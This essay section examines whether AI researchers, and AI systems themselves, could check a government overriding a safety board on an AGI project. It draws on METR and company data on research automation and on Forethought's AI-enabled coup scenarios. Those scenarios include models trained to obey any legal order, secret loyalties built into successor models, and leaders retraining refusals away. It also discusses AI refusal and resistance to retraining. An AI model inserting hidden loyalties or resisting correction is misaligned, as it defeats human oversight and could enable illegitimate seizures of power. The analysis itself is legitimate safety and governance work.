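Even if the state did force scientists to stay, it would still need their ideas. A commander can see whether an engineer has come to work and typed the commands, but not whether the engineer has had a good idea and kept quiet about it. Most experiments in AI research fail anyway, so someone who has stopped trying looks much like someone who has been unlucky. Even the KGB could not tell which was true of Lev Landau. A resentful engineer with access to the model is also a security risk, which gives managers a strong reason to let that person leave.

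Scientists and engineers have sometimes done good work under coercion. Stalin's police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he designed one of the best Soviet bombers of the war in a prison workshop. Pyotr Kapitsa did some of his finest physics after the Soviet government refused to let him leave. But Tupolev was working for his freedom and perhaps his life, and he wanted his country to win the war, while Kapitsa chose his own problems. The American government can't legally make threats that severe, and an engineer who thinks the project might kill everyone has less reason than Tupolev to want it to succeed.

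Compulsion works better for routine tasks, and the last stage of a training run may include many of them. If the code is finished and starting the run takes a known series of commands, the state can order an officer to enter them, and anyone competent can check that the officer did. People who stayed until the project no longer needed their ideas are the most exposed to such an order.

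## Scenarios and measurements: how long key staff stay hard to replace

A government that cannot force good ideas out of unwilling researchers might wait until it no longer needs them. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and if they succeed, a state AGI project could continue without its scientists. Several writers have imagined how this would happen, and since autumn 2026 there have also been measurements to compare with their scenarios.

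### A seized laboratory falls behind

jhallard imagines a government taking control of an AI company. In the middle of the story, a compelled change to a model is followed by slow delivery and senior departures. The details are invented, but jhallard thinks the mechanisms are real.

The scenario starts with a contract dispute. The government gets an existing model on its own terms, but within three months competitors have better ones. It demands the newest model and finds that it refuses some military and surveillance tasks. When the government compels the company to train those refusals away, staff work less hard and a few leave. The departures lead investors to value the company less, which is dangerous because it has promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of computing power with money it hasn't raised yet. The government guarantees the debts in return for board seats. It also brings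 in classified work, and the clearance rules split the staff into groups that cannot talk freely with each other. Customers gradually leave, more researchers quit, and the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

Key staff are hard to replace because of their tacit knowledge. According to jhallard, experiments at frontier laboratories often succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and a disappointing training run can take careful investigation to understand. Meta offered researchers from rival laboratories packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet in early 2026 it still had not regained its place among the leading American companies. A government that hired replacements after a walkout could have similar trouble. But Meta's experience also suggests that star researchers matter less than the teams around them, in which case losing three or four of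 them would harm a project less than jhallard supposes.

A state monopoly would avoid much of the collapse because it has no investors to lose. Work would still slow down, and people who left would still be hard to replace. Even these effects could be serious in a close race, since jhallard put the American lead over Chinese companies at about seven months.

### Waiting for the researchers to matter less

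jhallard then turns against the scenario. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks when a government squeezes it. One that depends on 15 executives overseeing automated research looks more like a defence contractor, and governments have decades of practice at managing those. Both numbers are illustrations, and jhallard did not count anyone. The argument needs only the direction of change, because officials can replace an executive or threaten one with personal liability, but have few such tools for a large research staff.

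A patient government could therefore leave the companies alone until automation had made their key staff replaceable, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience". jhallard thinks this may be the most likely outcome in the long run, but doubts that politicians will wait. It is also unclear how far automation will go. The last 50 employees may be the ones whose judgment no machine can copy, and they would keep enormous leverage.

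Fifteen people could more easily agree to refuse than 200 could, but in a state project the leaders who overrode the veto would probably have appointed all fifteen.

Lovely makes the same argument from the researchers' side. They are trying to make themselves obsolete, and if they succeed, they will lose their leverage before everyone else does. Lovely expects full automation of AI research to take longer than some in the industry predict, and urges staff to use their power while they have it. That advice is hard to apply if refusal is meant to remain as a check after a government overrides a veto on an AGI project, because no government has done so yet and staff have no such override to resist. The Manhattan Project's scientists also had their greatest leverage before most of them had a reason to use it.

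### Rulers who need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the argument from laboratories to whole governments in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might stop cooperating. AI systems that could do all of those jobs, and that obeyed one person, would end that dependence, so strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force.

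Davidson says in an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a leader who wants more power than the law allows has to recruit people with moral standards of their own. The leader must therefore find justifications they can accept and avoid the most brazen steps. Davidson also mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed back power because too much of society was unhappy with them and the country could not function without those people's cooperation. With capable enough AI, the leaders might have replaced the people who would not cooperate.

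One of Forethought's coup scenarios resembles overriding a safety board, although that would not itself be a coup. A leading AI project builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers persuade the project that these would harm productivity. The system then carries out orders that are legal but wrong, which could include building hidden loyalties into its successors. If a president persuaded Congress to repeal the board's powers, a training run the board had tried to forbid would become legal, and this system would start it if told to.

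Forethought's argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. An AGI project could stop depending on key staff earlier, because that would only require AI that is good enough at one kind of work.

### Long tasks and short ones

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

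The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon for public models had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, the horizon would grow about tenfold, to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

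METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Each doubling also doesn't represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to thirty was much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

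For the question of replacing key staff, METR's choice of tasks and of people to compare AI with matters more than these errors. The tasks have answers that a computer can check, and the people METR timed were skilled but not irreplaceable. A 27-hour horizon is good evidence that AI can do much of what a competent new engineer would do in the first days of a job. But the people who could delay a state project by months are valuable for their knowledge of one particular system and their judgment about what to try next, which METR's tasks don't measure.

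Figures from inside the companies are much lower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. For September, the estimate was that the best models could complete tasks of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this was 133 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 177 times what Google found, which implies tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes. Real work is messier than a test, and agents can take on much less at 80% reliability than at 50%.

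OpenAI's figures for November also varied widely between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

### Who still has to steer

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. People still decided what to work on and which results to pursue. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

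The need for intervention may not give key staff much leverage, because any competent engineer might have been able to provide it. If so, a project that lost its key staff could use borrowed contractors for much of this work.

One detail from OpenAI is more worrying for key staff. Researchers there were asking agents for help with broken experiments instead of asking colleagues. Teams that held office hours for this purpose noticed that fewer people came, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to an internal support channel also fell. Knowing why internal systems break is a classic kind of tacit knowledge, and some of it is evidently now available from agents, which will still be there if the staff who held office hours resign.

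### Work that calls for judgment

AI has done worse at work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing a useful test is much closer than fixing code to the work that makes a leading researcher hard to replace. Leading researchers are still better at it than models, but it is hard to tell from exercises like these by how much. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but said that understanding this more fully would take much more work. The cause of this weakness may remain after the current scores are out of date. Companies improve their models by rewarding correct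 answers, and it can take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good one.

### What a walkout would cost now

Another approach is to estimate how much AI has already sped up a whole laboratory. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

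Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is under half, because Anthropic was also giving its researchers more computing power for experiments. The argument uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a walkout would slow a project. If a project lost half of its research labour and kept all its computers, progress would fall to 68% of its former pace, and a twelve-month job would take about seventeen and a half months. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays would mean that AI did three-quarters of the work. Every human researcher could then leave, and the same job would take only fourteen months. In that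 case, leaders would have no reason to accept a four-month pause to prevent a walkout that would delay them by two months.

The second calculation underestimates human leverage today, because those agents worked under human direction and would have achieved far less without it. The formula also treats all research labour as interchangeable, but key staff are by definition hard to replace. The calculation does show that staff can lose their leverage well before AI can do everything. Each piece of work that passes to AI shortens the delay that a walkout would cause.

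Forecasters disagree about how long key staff will stay hard to replace. By the AI Futures Project's definition, AI becomes a "superhuman AI researcher" when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now expect this to happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. Naam thinks such forecasts are badly wrong, because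 agents' performance on real work inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than predicted.

Even if the AI Futures Project is right, staff would not lose all their leverage as soon as AI crossed the group's threshold. Leaders facing a walkout would compare what AI could do alone with what it could do with the staff's help, and that help may still be useful. But however skilled the staff were on their own, their leaving would delay the work by a few months only if they were adding enough to what the AI could do without them.

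The order in which tasks are automated weakens the residual check. Leaders are most tempted to override a veto late in a project, when they mostly need people to watch the training run and fix what breaks. Checking training runs is among the tasks agents already do best. The researchers whose judgment is hardest to automate contribute most at the start, before there is any veto to override. An agent that misses one fault in five is still too unreliable to be left in charge of a run that ties up a whole data centre, so leaders would want experienced engineers at hand for some time yet, though perhaps not many.

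### When the AI refuses

If AI replaces key staff, perhaps it could also refuse in their place. Forethought recommends that developers include rules against helping with coups in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In its own such document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic observes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and worries that AI could remove this check by replacing them. It asks Claude to regard itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic makes the request, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

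Whether this would cover an override depends on how the leaders went about it. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether the people seeking power are using a fair process, are still accountable, and are acting openly. A president who secretly ignored a board created by Congress would do badly on all three. The case would be harder if the president announced an emergency and let the courts review it.

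The biggest difficulty for human staff who want to refuse is that each must either go first or wait for fifteen colleagues. AI refusal would avoid this because copies of a model have much the same dispositions. This similarity is also a danger, because leaders could change every copy with a single round of training, whereas they would have to win over 200 engineers one by one.

An AI agent may also have far less information than the engineer it replaces. Someone can ask it to repair a crashed training job without mentioning that a board has forbidden the run, and it has no colleagues who might tell it. The Army had to work hard to compartmentalize its wartime scientists, but compartmentalizing AI agents takes no effort because each one receives only the information its operators give it.

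Refusal by most AI systems may not be enough either. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if a tenth of the military AI systems were secretly loyal to its leader and the rest stood aside. Leaders whose best model refuses could also turn to a slightly worse one that obeys, as the Pentagon turned to other companies when Anthropic refused its terms.

The obvious objection is that whoever controls a model's training can decide what it refuses. In jhallard's scenario, the model's refusals delay the government only until it forces the company to remove them. Anthropic does not want Claude to fight back in such a case. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, even if the company's own official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude could withdraw its help but should not deceive anyone, sabotage the work or resist retraining. Anthropic reasons that nobody can yet check an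 AI's values well enough to trust it to resist correction. A model that could reliably defeat its government's attempts to retrain it would be close to what a safety board exists to prevent.

One reply is that retraining the models takes skilled people, who can refuse to do it. As long as that is true, refusal by staff and refusal by AI protect each other. Once AI does this work too, leaders would have to get a model to train its successor not to refuse. Forethought wants AI systems that do research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. This would fail if the leaders had even one capable model without such limits, so Forethought also recommends security strong enough to stop senior executives from getting access to unrestricted models without authorization. In a state project, the people granting authorization might be the same people who overrode the board.

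Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. But they argue that one person could not remove some of them, such as oversight by other parts of government, and that leaders may never think of seizing power unless they see an easy opportunity. The second argument helps little after an override, when the leaders have already made up their minds. The first is stronger if Congress or an outside auditor can test the project's models and notice if they stop refusing. Leaders could still train the refusals away, but this would take some time, and they would have to explain the change to someone they did not appoint.
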